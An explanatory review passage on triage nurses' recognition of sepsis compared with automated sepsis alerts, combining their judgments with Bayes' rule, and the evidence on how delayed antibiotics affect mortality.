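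The nurses' accuracy also depended on the outcome. They predicted admission to intensive care better than any of the five scores, but they predicted death worse than four of them. Bonadia and colleagues suggest two possible explanations, which the data can't distinguish. The first is that nurses may be judging who needs urgent treatment rather than who is most likely to die. The patients who died had a median age of 81, and intensive care may not have been able to help some of them. The second is that the triage category influences who gets an intensive care bed, so the nurses were partly predicting the effects of their own decisions.

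### Putting a name to it

A patient's triage category is a poor substitute for a clinician's suspicion of infection. In *Clinical Gestalt to Predict Bacterial Infection and Mortality in Emergency Department Patients*, Espejo, Nieves-Ortega and colleagues (2025) asked attending physicians in Basel, Switzerland, to rate the chance of bacterial infection in 444 patients who had signs of an infection and abnormal vital signs. The physicians gave their ratings after a brief first look, before any laboratory results. Their ratings predicted bacterial infection with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.63 for the triage category. This gap doesn't show that nurses recognize infection less well than physicians, because the nurses weren't asked to judge it. Patients with bacterial infections, viral infections and no infection had the same median triage level, and they may all have needed attention equally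 soon.

*Audit of a computerized version of the Manchester triage system* (Dewitte, Scheurwegs and colleagues, 2022) examines sepsis more directly. It checked two triage tools at Antwerp University Hospital against 28,213 visits, of which 189 (0.7 percent) involved sepsis under the Sepsis-3 definition. The first tool is the Manchester Triage System, a set of flowcharts that includes the option "possible sepsis." A patient qualifies with any one of three signs: fast breathing, an altered mental state or low blood pressure. The second is a separate screening form that nurses fill in for every patient. It raises an alert if the nurse marks a suspected new infection and the patient has either an altered mental state or at least two abnormal readings among temperature, pulse and breathing rate.

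The published sensitivity of the triage system is 47.6 percent, but that figure includes 31 septic patients whom the nurses had put in the most urgent category, "red," without necessarily suspecting sepsis. The published specificity of 99.4 percent seems to leave out the red patients who were not septic. According to the audit's breakdown, the nurses labeled 231 patients "possible sepsis," and 59 of them were septic, which gives the label a sensitivity of 31 percent and a PPV of 26 percent. The screening form identified 52 percent of septic patients, but only about one in ten of its alerts was correct. Using both together identified 64 percent.

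These figures are low, but they are an imperfect measure of what the nurses perceived. The triage software showed the definition of "possible sepsis" only when a nurse hovered over a symbol, and it wasn't connected to the vital signs she had entered elsewhere. Among patients with a suspected infection, 425 had at least one of the three signs but didn't get the label. Nearly two thirds of the patients who were labelled had none of the signs. The nurses were either misapplying the rule or using their own idea of what sepsis looks like, and the audit data aren't enough to determine which. The audit also covers the first year and a half of the COVID-19 pandemic, when many patients labelled as possibly septic turned out to have COVID pneumonia.

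The nurses recognized that patients were urgent more often than they identified sepsis. About two thirds of the septic patients either got the sepsis label or went into one of the two most urgent categories, which call for attention within ten minutes. The rest went into categories that allow a wait of one or two hours. Every septic patient whom the triage system missed received antibiotics before leaving the department, so someone else caught the sepsis later. The miss may have delayed treatment, but Dewitte and colleagues had no reliable record of when patients got the antibiotics.

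### Suspecting it and writing it down

Researchers get very different results depending on whether they ask staff if a patient is septic or search the records for the word. Two studies show this, though both were of ambulance crews, not nurses. In *Paramedic Recognition of Sepsis in the Prehospital Setting*, paramedics recorded whether they thought each patient was septic. They identified 52 of the 71 patients whom emergency physicians later diagnosed with sepsis, a sensitivity of 73 percent, with a specificity of 79 percent. *Early Identification of Sepsis by Emergency Medical Services* searched the crews' documentation for "suspected sepsis." The crews had written it for only 3 patients, including 2 of the 12 who were septic. For 4 others they had written "suspected infection."

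The studies involved different services and different patients, and a sample of 12 is too small to prove much. The paramedics may also have influenced the physicians whose diagnosis counted as the right answer. Still, it is plausible that people suspect sepsis much more often than they document it, particularly when no form prompts them to.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Algorithmic Alerts Among Hospitalized Pediatric Patients in Qatar* recorded both the alert and clinicians' suspicion in the same patients. Of the 220 children who met the criteria for sepsis, the alert caught 64 and the clinicians' recorded suspicion caught 12. But the alert raised 659 flags and was right 10 percent of the time, while the clinicians flagged only 35 children and were right 34 percent of the time. (The paper calls these percentages sensitivity, but its own table shows they are positive predictive values.) Sick children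 on a ward are very different from adults at triage, and the clinicians weren't necessarily nurses.

Together, the figures from Antwerp and Qatar show that a clinician's written suspicion of sepsis is worth taking seriously, but the absence of one is very weak evidence against sepsis. A nurse who disagrees with an AI sepsis alert, however, has considered sepsis and decided against it. Her judgment ought to be better evidence than a blank field, but none of these studies measured how reliable it is.

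The best evidence on considered judgments comes from physicians, and it's useful here only as a comparison. Knack, Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Early Physician Gestalt Versus Usual Screening Tools for the Prediction of Sepsis*, asked emergency physicians to rate the chance of sepsis from 0 to 100 for 2,484 critically ill patients at an American safety-net hospital, within 15 minutes of each patient's arrival. Eleven percent of the patients had a discharge diagnosis of sepsis. The physicians' ratings had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.84 for a statistical model built from the same hospital's data and 0.66 or 0.67 for the bedside scores in common use.

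Morgenstern (2024), an emergency physician who admits to disliking decision tools, believes the result but lists good reasons for caution in *Gestalt is better than decision tools for identifying sepsis*. The diagnosis came from discharge codes, which can include sepsis that began days after the patient arrived. The physicians knew they would be asked about sepsis, which may have prompted them to consider it. Many patients had too few measurements at 15 minutes to calculate the scores properly. The patients were also all critically ill, but the difficult cases are patients who look fairly well on arrival and get much sicker over the next day. Physicians rated the likelihood of sepsis as low in ten of the septic patients, yet all ten got antibiotics in the emergency department, which suggests that doctors who think sepsis unlikely may still take the possibility seriously.

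A triage nurse has a few minutes and a line of people waiting, so the 0.90 may not apply to her. But that figure does show that a quick human impression can contain a lot of information about sepsis when someone asks for it directly.

### Patients who don't look septic

The patients whom people miss tend to lack the signs that people look for. Filbin, Thorsen and colleagues (2018), in *Challenges and Opportunities for Emergency Department Sepsis Screening at Triage*, reviewed three months of adult visits to a large urban emergency department, 19,670 in all. Fifty of those patients developed septic shock while they were there, meaning in this study that staff had to start drugs to hold up their blood pressure and then sent them to intensive care. These were among the sickest septic patients a nurse will ever see, and 15 of them died in the hospital. Yet when they arrived:

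- Only 5 of the 50 had a fever.
- 30 had a systolic blood pressure (the upper number) of 100 or more.
- 28 had complaints that didn't point clearly to an infection, such as confusion, fainting or chest pain.

One was an 82-year-old who came in dizzy, with a normal temperature, an unremarkable blood pressure of 128 and a pulse of 44. The clinicians attributed the dizziness to the slow pulse and sent the patient to cardiac intensive care, where the cause turned out to be a urinary tract infection. The patient had neither the fast pulse nor the fever that would have suggested sepsis.

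Reviewers judged from the charts, without asking the nurses, how likely the treating clinicians had thought a bacterial infection was before any test results. By the reviewers' ratings, infection had seemed "probable" to the clinicians in 21 cases, "possible" in 28 and "unlikely" in one. So the clinicians had rarely ruled infection out, but in most cases they had another explanation that seemed at least as good. Staff sent only 3 of the 50 (6 percent) to an area for less urgent patients, compared with 25 of 141 (18 percent) in an earlier group with septic shock at the same hospital.

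Two findings from Filbin and colleagues matter to a nurse who is about to disagree with an alert. First, a reassuring blood pressure can fall quickly. Nearly all of the 50 patients eventually had a systolic pressure below 90, and half of those got there within about 40 minutes of triage. Second, a simple vital-sign check (systolic pressure under 100, or a pulse higher than the systolic pressure) identified 60 percent of the patients at triage, compared with 28 percent for the quick SOFA, and all of them at some point in the department.

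The second is that 44 of the 50 had a risk factor such as age over 65, active cancer, dialysis or a recent major operation. Beebe's patient with leukemia and Hart's patient on dialysis would probably both have qualified. These risk factors are a reason to be slower to dismiss an alert when the patient's temperature and blood pressure look fine. They don't show that the alert is right, because plenty of people without sepsis have them too.

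Sepsis is also easy to miss when the patient's complaint is vague. Wallgren, Antonsson and colleagues (2016), in *Longer time to antibiotics and higher mortality among septic patients*, studied patients who came to a Stockholm emergency department in 2008 with "decreased general condition," the term triage nurses there use for patients who are generally unwell. Among 61 of these patients with sepsis according to their discharge codes, emergency doctors had named sepsis in the notes of 15. They had named it for none of the 61 comparison patients, who had the same complaint but no sepsis.

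The septic patients had a median temperature of 37.3°C (99.1°F), and about half had an altered mental state. One in three died in the hospital, compared with 11 percent of 516 septic patients who came in with more specific complaints. The first group also waited an hour and a half longer for antibiotics. Their death rate was still higher after the researchers adjusted for age, other illnesses and triage priority, though they may have been frailer in ways the adjustment didn't capture.

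Doctors had named sepsis for 25 percent of the patients with vague complaints and for 166 of the other 516 patients (32 percent). Chance could explain the difference, so these figures don't clearly show that a vague complaint hid the sepsis from the doctors. They seldom wrote the word for anybody, which may again reflect note-taking more than recognition. A screening checklist caught more of the vague cases (63 percent) but wrongly flagged about a third of the comparison patients. The checklist also counted a doctor's order for cultures or antibiotics as a sign of infection, so its results depended partly on the judgment it was meant to improve on.

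In the Stockholm data, nurses gave one of the two highest triage priorities to 23 of the 61 septic patients with vague complaints, but to only 8 of the 61 without sepsis. So they could often tell that something more serious was wrong even when the complaint was vague. They still put more than 60 percent of these septic patients in the slower categories.

### What worries a nurse

Nurses use some information that never reaches the software's data. Bonadia and colleagues mention a family's account of what the patient is normally like, and the ambulance crew's account of how the patient has changed on the way in. Researchers have studied this on hospital wards as "nurse worry". *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, a systematic review by Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015), reports that nurses often recognize that a patient is getting worse through intuition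 rather than routine vital signs. Some hospitals therefore let a nurse call the rapid response team because of worry alone.

Nurses' worry leaves traces in the record that colleagues may not see. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* notes that nurses write their concerns in places such as flowsheet comments, which other staff rarely open. On paper, a nurse could circle a value in red or clip a note to the front of the chart, but electronic records have no good equivalent. CONCERN, the system described in that paper, is meant to fill that gap by predicting deterioration from how nurses chart, more than from the values they enter. Kelly Gleason, a nurse researcher at Johns Hopkins, gives examples in CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*. A worried nurse takes vital signs more often than usual, or in the middle of the night when staff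 normally let patients sleep, and gives more of the drugs prescribed "as needed."

A year-long randomized trial of the CONCERN system, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, included more than 60,000 patients in 74 hospital units. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, monitored patients had a more than 35 percent lower risk of death and a 7.5 percent lower risk of sepsis, and went home more than half a day sooner on average. Columbia led the trial, so this is the developers' own account.

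Monitored patients were about 25 percent more likely to move to intensive care, although the trial's published protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, had aimed to reduce unanticipated transfers. Since fewer monitored patients died, the most likely explanation is that staff moved patients earlier, while intensive care could still help them. Gleason asks whether all of those early transfers were needed.

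The trial is strong evidence that nurses' behavior contains information that vital signs don't, and that patients do better when the whole team can see it. It's weaker support for dismissing an alert at triage, for two reasons. First, CONCERN works on wards, where nurses watch the same patients for hours or days and a change in their charting can stand out, while a triage nurse has known the patient for five minutes. Second, the research on worry is about nurses who think something is wrong when the numbers look fine. When a nurse disagrees with a sepsis alert, she is reassured despite the software's warning, and the research doesn't show that her lack of worry is safe to rely on.

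At triage, the nearest equivalent to those charting patterns is the free-text note. *Sepsis Prediction at Emergency Department Triage Using Natural Language Processing* reports that Brann's language-processing model, which combined nurses' notes with the other triage data, predicted sepsis with 87 percent sensitivity and 85 percent specificity. The researchers could also highlight which words in a note raised or lowered the prediction. If a hospital runs a tool like this, the prediction may already include the observation that makes a nurse doubt the alert, provided she typed it before the alert fired. Free text isn't among the listed inputs to Epic's version 2, so her observation is more likely to be new information there.

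### Does experience help?

Nobody seems to have measured whether experienced triage nurses recognize sepsis more accurately than new ones. All the nurses in the Rome study had completed a formal certification, but Bonadia and colleagues didn't compare them by years of practice. They speculate that triage may be what psychologists call a "kind" learning environment, where similar cases recur, feedback is quick and accurate, and intuition improves as a result.

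It is doubtful that experience teaches triage nurses to recognize sepsis. A triage nurse sees a patient for a few minutes before handing over to someone else, and the diagnosis may take days. Unless she looks up the record later, she won't find out that the dizzy man she sent to the waiting room was septic, so she can't learn from the mistake. Experience could even make her more confident without making her more accurate.

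Dewitte and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which expert nurses using the latest version of the Manchester system agreed more closely with one another. But nurses can agree and all be wrong, particularly about patients with no fever and a normal blood pressure. The researchers' audit in Antwerp points to a more practical remedy, because many of the errors involved signs that nurses had recorded but the triage software had not used. They recommend that abnormal vital signs trigger the "possible sepsis" option automatically. They also mention a study in which a redesigned triage screen more than doubled the correct recording of breathing rate, which is easy to skip on a busy shift.

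## How likely is sepsis when the alert says yes and the nurse says no?

The accuracy figures for alerts and for nurses both include the many patients on whom the two agree, so neither figure gives the chance of sepsis when the alert fires and the nurse thinks the patient isn't septic. Bayes' rule can combine the two judgments into one probability, but the result depends a good deal on assumptions, including one about whether nurses and software tend to get the same patients wrong.

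### Bayes' rule in odds

The rule is easiest to use with odds instead of probabilities. Odds compare the number of septic patients with the number of non-septic ones, so a 20 percent chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The rule is:

odds after a finding = odds before it × the likelihood ratio of the finding

The likelihood ratio for an alert that fires is the alert's sensitivity divided by (1 minus its specificity). For a nurse's judgment of "not septic," it is (1 minus the nurse's sensitivity) divided by the nurse's specificity. This is the rate at which the nurse wrongly clears septic patients divided by the rate at which the nurse correctly clears non-septic ones. A ratio above 1 raises the odds of sepsis, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

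The example below uses a sepsis rate of 3.3 percent, the rate at Tufts in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The alert is ESM v2, which had a sensitivity of 62 percent and a specificity of 87.6 percent there. Nobody has measured the real figures for the nurse, so the example uses an invented sensitivity of 80 percent and specificity of 85 percent.

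1. Before anyone assesses the patient, the odds are 0.033 ÷ 0.967, or 0.034.
2. The nurse judges "not septic." Her likelihood ratio is 0.20 ÷ 0.85, or 0.24, which brings the odds down to 0.008. The chance of sepsis is now about 0.8 percent.
3. The alert fires. Its likelihood ratio is 0.62 ÷ 0.124, or 5.0, which brings the odds up to 0.040. The chance is now about 3.9 percent.

The order of the last two steps makes no difference to the answer. The quality of the alert does, as these results for the same nurse and the same starting rate show:

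| Alert | Likelihood ratio | Chance of sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| ESM v1, Michigan | 1.9 | 1.5% |
| ESM v2, Tufts | 5.0 | 3.9% |
| ESM v2, Emory | 10 | 7.4% |

The Emory ratio comes from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, and the version 1 ratio from the 2021 Michigan study. The resulting probabilities of sepsis aren't estimates for those two hospitals, because each had its own sepsis rate and nurses.

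The Tufts alert and the nurse's assessment nearly cancel out. The nurse's "no" divides the odds of sepsis by about four and the alert multiplies them by five, so the patient's probability of sepsis stays close to the initial 3.3 percent. The nurse's assessment has a larger effect than the version 1 alert but a smaller effect than the Emory alert.

The answer depends just as much on the nurse's accuracy. If she catches only 50 percent of septic patients and correctly clears 90 percent of the others, her "not septic" is much less reassuring, with a likelihood ratio of 0.56. Combined with the Tufts alert, it puts the chance of sepsis at 8.7 percent. The calculation also treats every "not septic" alike, whether the nurse is nearly certain or very unsure.

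A hospital that knows its alert's PPV can skip a step, because the PPV already accounts for both the starting rate and the alert. At Tufts the PPV was 14.5 percent, or odds of 0.17. Multiplying those odds by the first nurse's likelihood ratio of 0.24 again gives a probability of just under 4 percent. The same calculation gives about 6.5 percent for Tufts patients under 34, whose alerts were rarer and more often right, and 3.6 percent for those over 69. But this assumes the nurse is equally accurate at every age. If she is more likely to miss sepsis in older patients, who may have it without a fever, 3.6 percent is too low.

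### The same calculation in patients

Among 1,000 patients, 33 would have sepsis. The first nurse and the Tufts alert would divide them up like this:

| | Septic | Not septic | Share septic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse suspects sepsis, alert fires | 16 | 18 | 48% |
| Nurse suspects sepsis, no alert | 10 | 127 | 7% |
| Nurse does not, alert fires | 4 | 102 | 4% |
| Nurse does not, no alert | 3 | 720 | 0.3% |

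The nurse disagrees with the alert about 106 patients, 4 of whom are septic. If she always decides that the alert is wrong, she will be right about 96 percent of the time. With one such disagreement a week, she will be wrong about twice a year, and because she works at triage, she may never hear about either case. She will therefore learn from experience that the alerts she disagrees with are nearly always false, which is true but doesn't show that ignoring them is safe.

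### Acting on either judgment, or only on both

A hospital could start the sepsis pathway when either the nurse or the alert points to sepsis, or only when both do. The counts above give the results of each rule.

| Start the pathway when | Septic patients caught (of 33) | Needless activations |
|---|---|---|
| Either one points to sepsis | 30 | 247 |
| The nurse suspects sepsis | 26 | 145 |
| The alert fires | 20 | 120 |
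| Both point to sepsis | 16 | 18 |

Requiring both an alert and the nurse's suspicion nearly eliminates needless activations but misses half of the septic patients. The nurse suspected sepsis in 10 of the 17 missed patients, but the alert did not flag them. Few hospitals would want the lack of an alert to override a nurse's concern, so this rule is a poor guide to handling disagreements.

The realistic choice is between following the nurse alone and acting on either the nurse's judgment or the alert. Acting on either catches 4 more septic patients but causes 102 more needless activations, about 25 for each extra case. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what an activation involves. Repeating vital signs for 25 patients is a much smaller burden than giving them all antibiotics and large infusions of fluid.

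*Comparison of two sepsis recognition methods* (2015) tested the stricter rule, under which a physician had to confirm the alert, in a pediatric emergency department. The combination had a sensitivity of 68.2 percent and a specificity of 99.6 percent for severe sepsis and septic shock. The alert alone had a positive predictive value of 2.5 percent, compared with 40.3 percent for physicians' judgment alone.

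Balamuth, Alpern and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Recognition of Pediatric Severe Sepsis in the Emergency Department*, studied a process that combined an alert based on vital signs with bedside identification by clinicians. Missed diagnoses fell by 76 percent, according to the American College of Emergency Physicians' *New pediatric protocol reduces missed sepsis diagnoses by 76 percent* (2017). *When Fever Hides Fire*, a systematic review of 13 studies in children, found automated screening most useful alongside a structured clinical assessment. These findings suggest that the alert and the clinician each catch something the other misses, but they don't settle which to believe when the two conflict.

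### One alert is not a whole stay

The Tufts likelihood ratio of 5.0 is less exact than it looks because it combines two figures measured over different periods. The sensitivity comes from the eight hours before sepsis began, while the specificity comes from entire stays. The researchers note that each figure makes sense alone but that the two don't belong together.

A triage nurse is dealing with one alert, early in the visit. If the calculation starts instead from the prediction-level PPV at Tufts, about 4 percent, the first nurse's "not septic" lowers the chance of sepsis to about 1 percent. For a first alert, the chance is probably between 1 percent and the 3.9 percent in the worked example.

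If version 2 fires in the first hour without a blood count, the alert has no usable likelihood ratio, because Epic advises hospitals to disregard those scores. If we give it a ratio of 1, the chance of sepsis stays at 0.8 percent, the figure based on the nurse's assessment alone. That figure depends on how well she recognizes sepsis.

### When both make the same mistake

Step 3 of the calculation implicitly assumes that the alert's mistakes are independent of the nurse's. It treats the alert as equally good at catching septic patients the nurse misses and septic patients in general, and as equally likely to fire on a non-septic patient whether she has cleared the patient or suspects sepsis.

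There are good reasons to doubt this. Epic's version 2 uses what nurses chart, so if a nurse records a confused patient as alert, both the software's score and other clinicians' judgment may be wrong. A septic patient with no fever and a normal pulse may look well to the nurse and also get a low score. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, goes further and claims that Epic's model "had learned clinician suspicion, not physiology." That claim fits version 1 better than version 2, whose accuracy mostly held up when researchers used only the scores from before clinicians' orders.

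Shared mistakes can raise or lower the probability of sepsis when the alert fires and the nurse disagrees, so they don't always make the alert less informative or the nurse safer to follow. In each row below, the nurse and the alert each keep their overall accuracy from before, and only the overlap between their judgments changes.

| Assumption | Septic, in the disagreement group | Not septic | Chance of sepsis |
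|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes are independent | 4.1 | 102 | 3.9% |
| Alert catches only 30% of the septic patients the nurse misses | 2.0 | 102 | 1.9% |
| Alert catches 90% of them | 5.9 | 102 | 5.5% |
| Alert fires on 40% of the non-septic patients the nurse wrongly suspects | 4.1 | 62 | 6.2% |
| The 30% and 40% assumptions together | 2.0 | 62 | 3.1% |

The figure is only 1.9 percent because the nurse and the software tend to miss the same cases. If the software usually misses the sepsis that the nurse misses, few of the patients flagged by the software but not the nurse are septic.

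The 6.2 percent is less intuitive. Suppose that patients with flu, who have a fever and a racing heart, often trigger false alerts and also lead the nurse to suspect sepsis. Fewer false alerts then occur in patients the nurse doesn't suspect, so septic patients make up a larger share of the group where the alert fires and the nurse disagrees.

The Massachusetts data partly show how much the software adds to a nurse's view. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports an AUROC of 0.86 among patients whom nurses triaged as "emergent" and 0.88 among "urgent" ones, close to the 0.89 for all patients. If the software only repeated the nurse's ranking, it would do no better than chance within each category.

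So the software adds information beyond the triage category. But the category isn't a judgment about sepsis, and the model kept scoring patients after triage, using laboratory results that the triage nurse didn't have.

### A hospital that recorded both judgments

The best way to find the sepsis rate when the alert and the nurse disagree is to record both judgments and count the cases. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* comes closest to this in adults. It covers 93,773 emergency visits to Intermountain Medical Center in Utah in 2009 and 2010, when an automated alert and a triage nurse's flag were both in use. There were 352 cases of severe sepsis or septic shock. The paper reports how many of them only the alert or only the nurse identified, and the rest of this table is calculated from the sensitivity of each.

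| Who identified the septic patient | Actual | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 169 | 146 |
| Alert only | 100 | 123 |
| Nurse only | 22 | 45 |
| Neither | 61 | 38 |

The alert was more likely to miss septic patients whom the nurses had also missed. It caught 88 percent of those the nurses had flagged but only 62 percent of those they hadn't. Even so, it found 100 septic patients whom the nurses hadn't flagged. Acting on either the alert or a nurse's flag would have caught 83 percent of the cases, compared with 54 percent for the nurses' flags alone.

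The paper doesn't report how many non-septic patients were flagged by the alert but not by nurses, but its other figures set limits. The alert fired on about 4,400 non-septic visits, and nurses flagged about 2,900 such visits. If those groups had no visits in common, 100 of the roughly 4,500 patients flagged only by the alert were septic, or 2 percent. If the alert also fired on every non-septic visit the nurses flagged, it was 100 of about 1,600, or 6 percent.

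That range looks similar to the results of the worked example, but the starting rate was far lower. Only 0.38 percent of visits involved severe sepsis, so a patient in the disagreement group was at least about six times as likely to have it as the average patient. The Utah alert had a likelihood ratio of 16, and the absence of a nurse's flag did little to offset it. The researchers counted only sepsis patients who went to intensive care, so some of the apparent false alerts may have been for milder sepsis.

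The missing flags are weak evidence about nurses' judgment, though. The triage screen showed nurses a question about new infection only if the patient had a fever, a fast pulse, low blood pressure or fast breathing. The paper's figures suggest that nurses got this question for 62 percent of the septic patients. If so, they never got it for some 134 of the 161 septic patients without a flag. The Utah data therefore mostly compare an alert with no opinion from the nurse, and the judgment of a nurse who has considered sepsis and rejected it should be more reliable than a missing flag.

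Physicians' rejections of alerts in children seem more reliable. In *Comparison of two sepsis recognition methods*, 2.5 percent of all children with an alert had severe sepsis or septic shock. The rate must have been higher when the physician confirmed the alert, so it was below 2.5 percent when the physician rejected it. However, a physician's examination of a child differs from a nurse's first look at an adult.

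Some hospitals already collect the data needed for a better estimate. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes an alert called COMPOSER at two emergency departments in San Diego. The nurse who receives it can disagree by answering "no infection suspected." Some of the patients who got that answer were septic, since the paper estimates how long such patients waited for antibiotics. But it doesn't report how many there were or what share of those answers were wrong. The Qatar study has the same gap. Staff managed 54 of the 659 children with an alert as septic, and the paper doesn't report how many of the other 605 had sepsis.

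A sound study would record the nurse's judgment before she sees the alert, then have reviewers who don't know her decision examine the chart of every patient in the disagreement group. Matching nurses' answers to the hospital's sepsis records wouldn't be enough, because the usual research definition misses septic patients whom nobody treats. If a nurse's "no" stops the treatment, she will appear to have been right even if the patient had sepsis.

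### What the nurse has seen and what the software has used

Until someone does that study, a nurse can't look up the likelihood ratio for an alert about a patient she has already cleared. But she can often work out whether it is nearer to 1 or to 5 by asking whether the alert is based on something she hasn't seen, and whether she has seen anything the software can't use.

Suppose the score rose because of a temperature of 38.4°C (101.1°F) and a pulse of 112, both of which the nurse charted ten minutes ago. She had already considered them when she decided the patient had flu and not sepsis, so multiplying her odds of sepsis by 5 would count them twice. The alert may still add a little information, since the software could have combined those readings with an old diagnosis she didn't know about, but the chance of sepsis should stay fairly close to her own estimate.

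Now suppose a blood test comes back after the nurse leaves the room and shows that the patient's kidneys are failing. The alert may deserve its full likelihood ratio or more. She judged the patient "not septic" when the kidneys seemed fine, so she needs to reassess the patient with the new result, and the probability that Bayes' rule gave using her earlier judgment is out of date.

The nurse's own observations can weaken an alert in the same way. A pulse of 120 is weaker evidence of sepsis in a man with a dislocated shoulder who cries out whenever he moves. But his pain has to explain every finding that triggered the alert, and it wouldn't explain low blood pressure. Some conditions that could explain the findings also make sepsis more likely, as leukemia did in Beebe's patient.

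Clinicians at the Utah hospital seem to have reasoned this way. They tended to reject alerts based on vital signs alone, so the hospital delayed the alert from 60 to 90 minutes after arrival to let more laboratory results come in. The alert's accuracy barely changed, but clinicians trusted it more. Rejecting the earlier alerts was reasonable, since vital signs alone added little that clinicians couldn't see for themselves. But it could also be a mistake, because software may detect a pattern in familiar numbers that a busy person has missed.

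Some products make the two questions easier for a nurse to answer than others. The COMPOSER alert that Boussina and colleagues describe lists the main reasons for its prediction, so she can compare them with what she already knew. If an alert shows only a score, she has to search the chart for changes since she assessed the patient.

*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a newer version of COMPOSER that uses a language model to draw on clinical notes when the original model's prediction is uncertain. A nurse using such a system can't assume that the alert left out an observation just because she wrote it in a note instead of a data field.

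## What does each mistake cost the patient?

If the worked example above is roughly right, a patient has about a 4 percent chance of sepsis when the nurse disagrees with the alert. Whether that is small enough to ignore depends on how each mistake would harm the patient. If staff don't treat a patient who has sepsis, he gets antibiotics late. If they put him through the sepsis pathway for an illness he doesn't have, he gets unnecessary needles, drugs and fluid, and his real illness may go untreated in the meantime.

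### What an hour of delay costs

People often quote a figure of 7.6 percent lower survival for every hour without antibiotics. *The early antibiotic therapy in septic patients*, a review, takes it from a 2006 study by Kumar and colleagues of patients who were critically ill with septic shock between 1989 and 2004. Half of them waited six hours or more for an effective antibiotic after their blood pressure fell, and 56 percent died. Few patients are that sick when a nurse and an alert disagree.

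Later studies of emergency patients found smaller effects. In *The Timing of Early Antibiotics and Hospital Mortality in Sepsis*, Liu, Fielding-Singh and colleagues (2017) examined 35,000 patients from 21 emergency departments in Northern California, all of whom got antibiotics within six hours of arrival. Each hour of delay was associated with 9 percent higher odds of dying in the hospital, after adjusting for how sick the patients were in the first hour.

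Seymour, Gesten and colleagues (2017), in *Time to treatment and mortality during mandated emergency care for sepsis*, studied 49,331 patients at 149 hospitals in New York, which requires sepsis protocols. They measured how long staff took, once the protocol had begun, to draw cultures, measure lactate and give antibiotics. Each extra hour was associated with 4 percent higher odds of death. The death rate was about 3 percentage points higher when staff took six hours than when they finished within one.

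The third large study, *Risk of Misleading Conclusions in Observational Studies of Time-to-Antibiotics and Mortality* (Pak, Young and colleagues, 2023), casts more doubt on the link between delayed antibiotics and death. It covered 104,248 adults with suspected infection at five hospitals. In all three studies, delay mattered more for patients in shock, when blood pressure or blood flow to the organs is failing.

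| Rise in the odds of death per hour | Without shock | In shock |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 7% | 14% |
| Seymour and colleagues | 2% | 5% |
| Pak and colleagues | 3% (could be chance) | 7% |

The patient groups in Seymour and Liu don't match exactly. Seymour divided patients by whether they needed drugs to raise their blood pressure. Liu's "without shock" figure is for what doctors then called severe sepsis, an infection with signs of organ trouble, which is the closest of Liu's categories to Sepsis-3.

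In Liu and colleagues' severe sepsis group, an hour's delay in giving antibiotics added 0.4 percentage points to the death rate, or one extra death for every 250 patients. In the shock group, it added 1.8 points, or one for every 56. *Time-to-antibiotics and clinical outcomes in patients with sepsis and septic shock*, a Korean study of 3,035 patients, found a similar difference between the groups. Antibiotics within an hour were associated with odds of death a third lower in patients with shock, but the 15 percent reduction in patients without shock wasn't statistically significant.

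Delaying antibiotics may also make survivors sicker. Relias Media's *Delaying Antibiotics in Patients with Suspected Infection Increases Risk of Septic Shock* describes a study in which each hour of delay raised the risk of progressing to shock by 4 percent.

### Why the hourly figures may be wrong

None of these studies randomly assigned patients to wait. Staff treat the sickest patients first, who are also the most likely to die. *Early diagnosis of sepsis in emergency departments, time to treatment* reports that in 24 Norwegian emergency departments, 13.6 percent of patients who got antibiotics within an hour died within 30 days, compared with 5.9 percent of those who got them in the third hour. Fast treatment almost certainly didn't cause the extra deaths. In Liu's raw figures, the patients treated first also had the highest death rate, and the harm from delay appeared only after statistical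 adjustment.

Bias can also make delay look more harmful than it is, if the patients who wait are frailer than their records show, as may have happened in the Stockholm study. Seymour and colleagues calculated that a hidden factor of this kind could explain their result only if it raised the odds of death by more than 35 percent and was at least twice as common in patients treated an hour later. Frailty could easily raise the odds that much, but it's harder to believe that it becomes twice as common with each hour's wait.

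Pak and colleagues found that the result depends on how researchers analyze the data. Adjusting for more factors, leaving out patients with very long delays and separating shock from milder illness changed the size of the effect and sometimes its direction. When they stopped assuming that every hour of delay does equal harm, every hour still mattered in shock, but in sepsis without shock only delays of more than six hours were associated with higher mortality.

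Fitting a straight line, with the same added risk for every hour of delay, can hide that pattern. If harm begins only after six hours, the line will spread the deaths caused by longer delays across all the hours and make even the first hour look dangerous. This is a plausible problem for Seymour's study, which included delays of up to 12 hours, but less so for Liu's, which included delays only up to six.

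Other data also cast doubt on the idea that the first hour matters most. *Optimal timing of antibiotics administration for sepsis or septic shock*, a single-center study from January 2026, found that patients treated in the second hour did about as well as those treated in the first, and somewhat better than those who waited more than three hours. *Delays to Antibiotics in the Emergency Department and Risk of Mortality* found that children's risk of death began to rise later than the researchers had expected, although some of the children may not have had sepsis.

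A randomized trial would avoid most of these biases, and a European one compared faster and slower care for suspected sepsis in emergency departments. Patients received antibiotics after an average of 40 minutes in the faster group and 113 minutes in the slower group, with no difference in deaths. But if each hour of delay raises the death rate by 0.4 percentage points, the 73-minute gap would raise it by only about half a point, and a trial would need tens of thousands of patients to detect that reliably.

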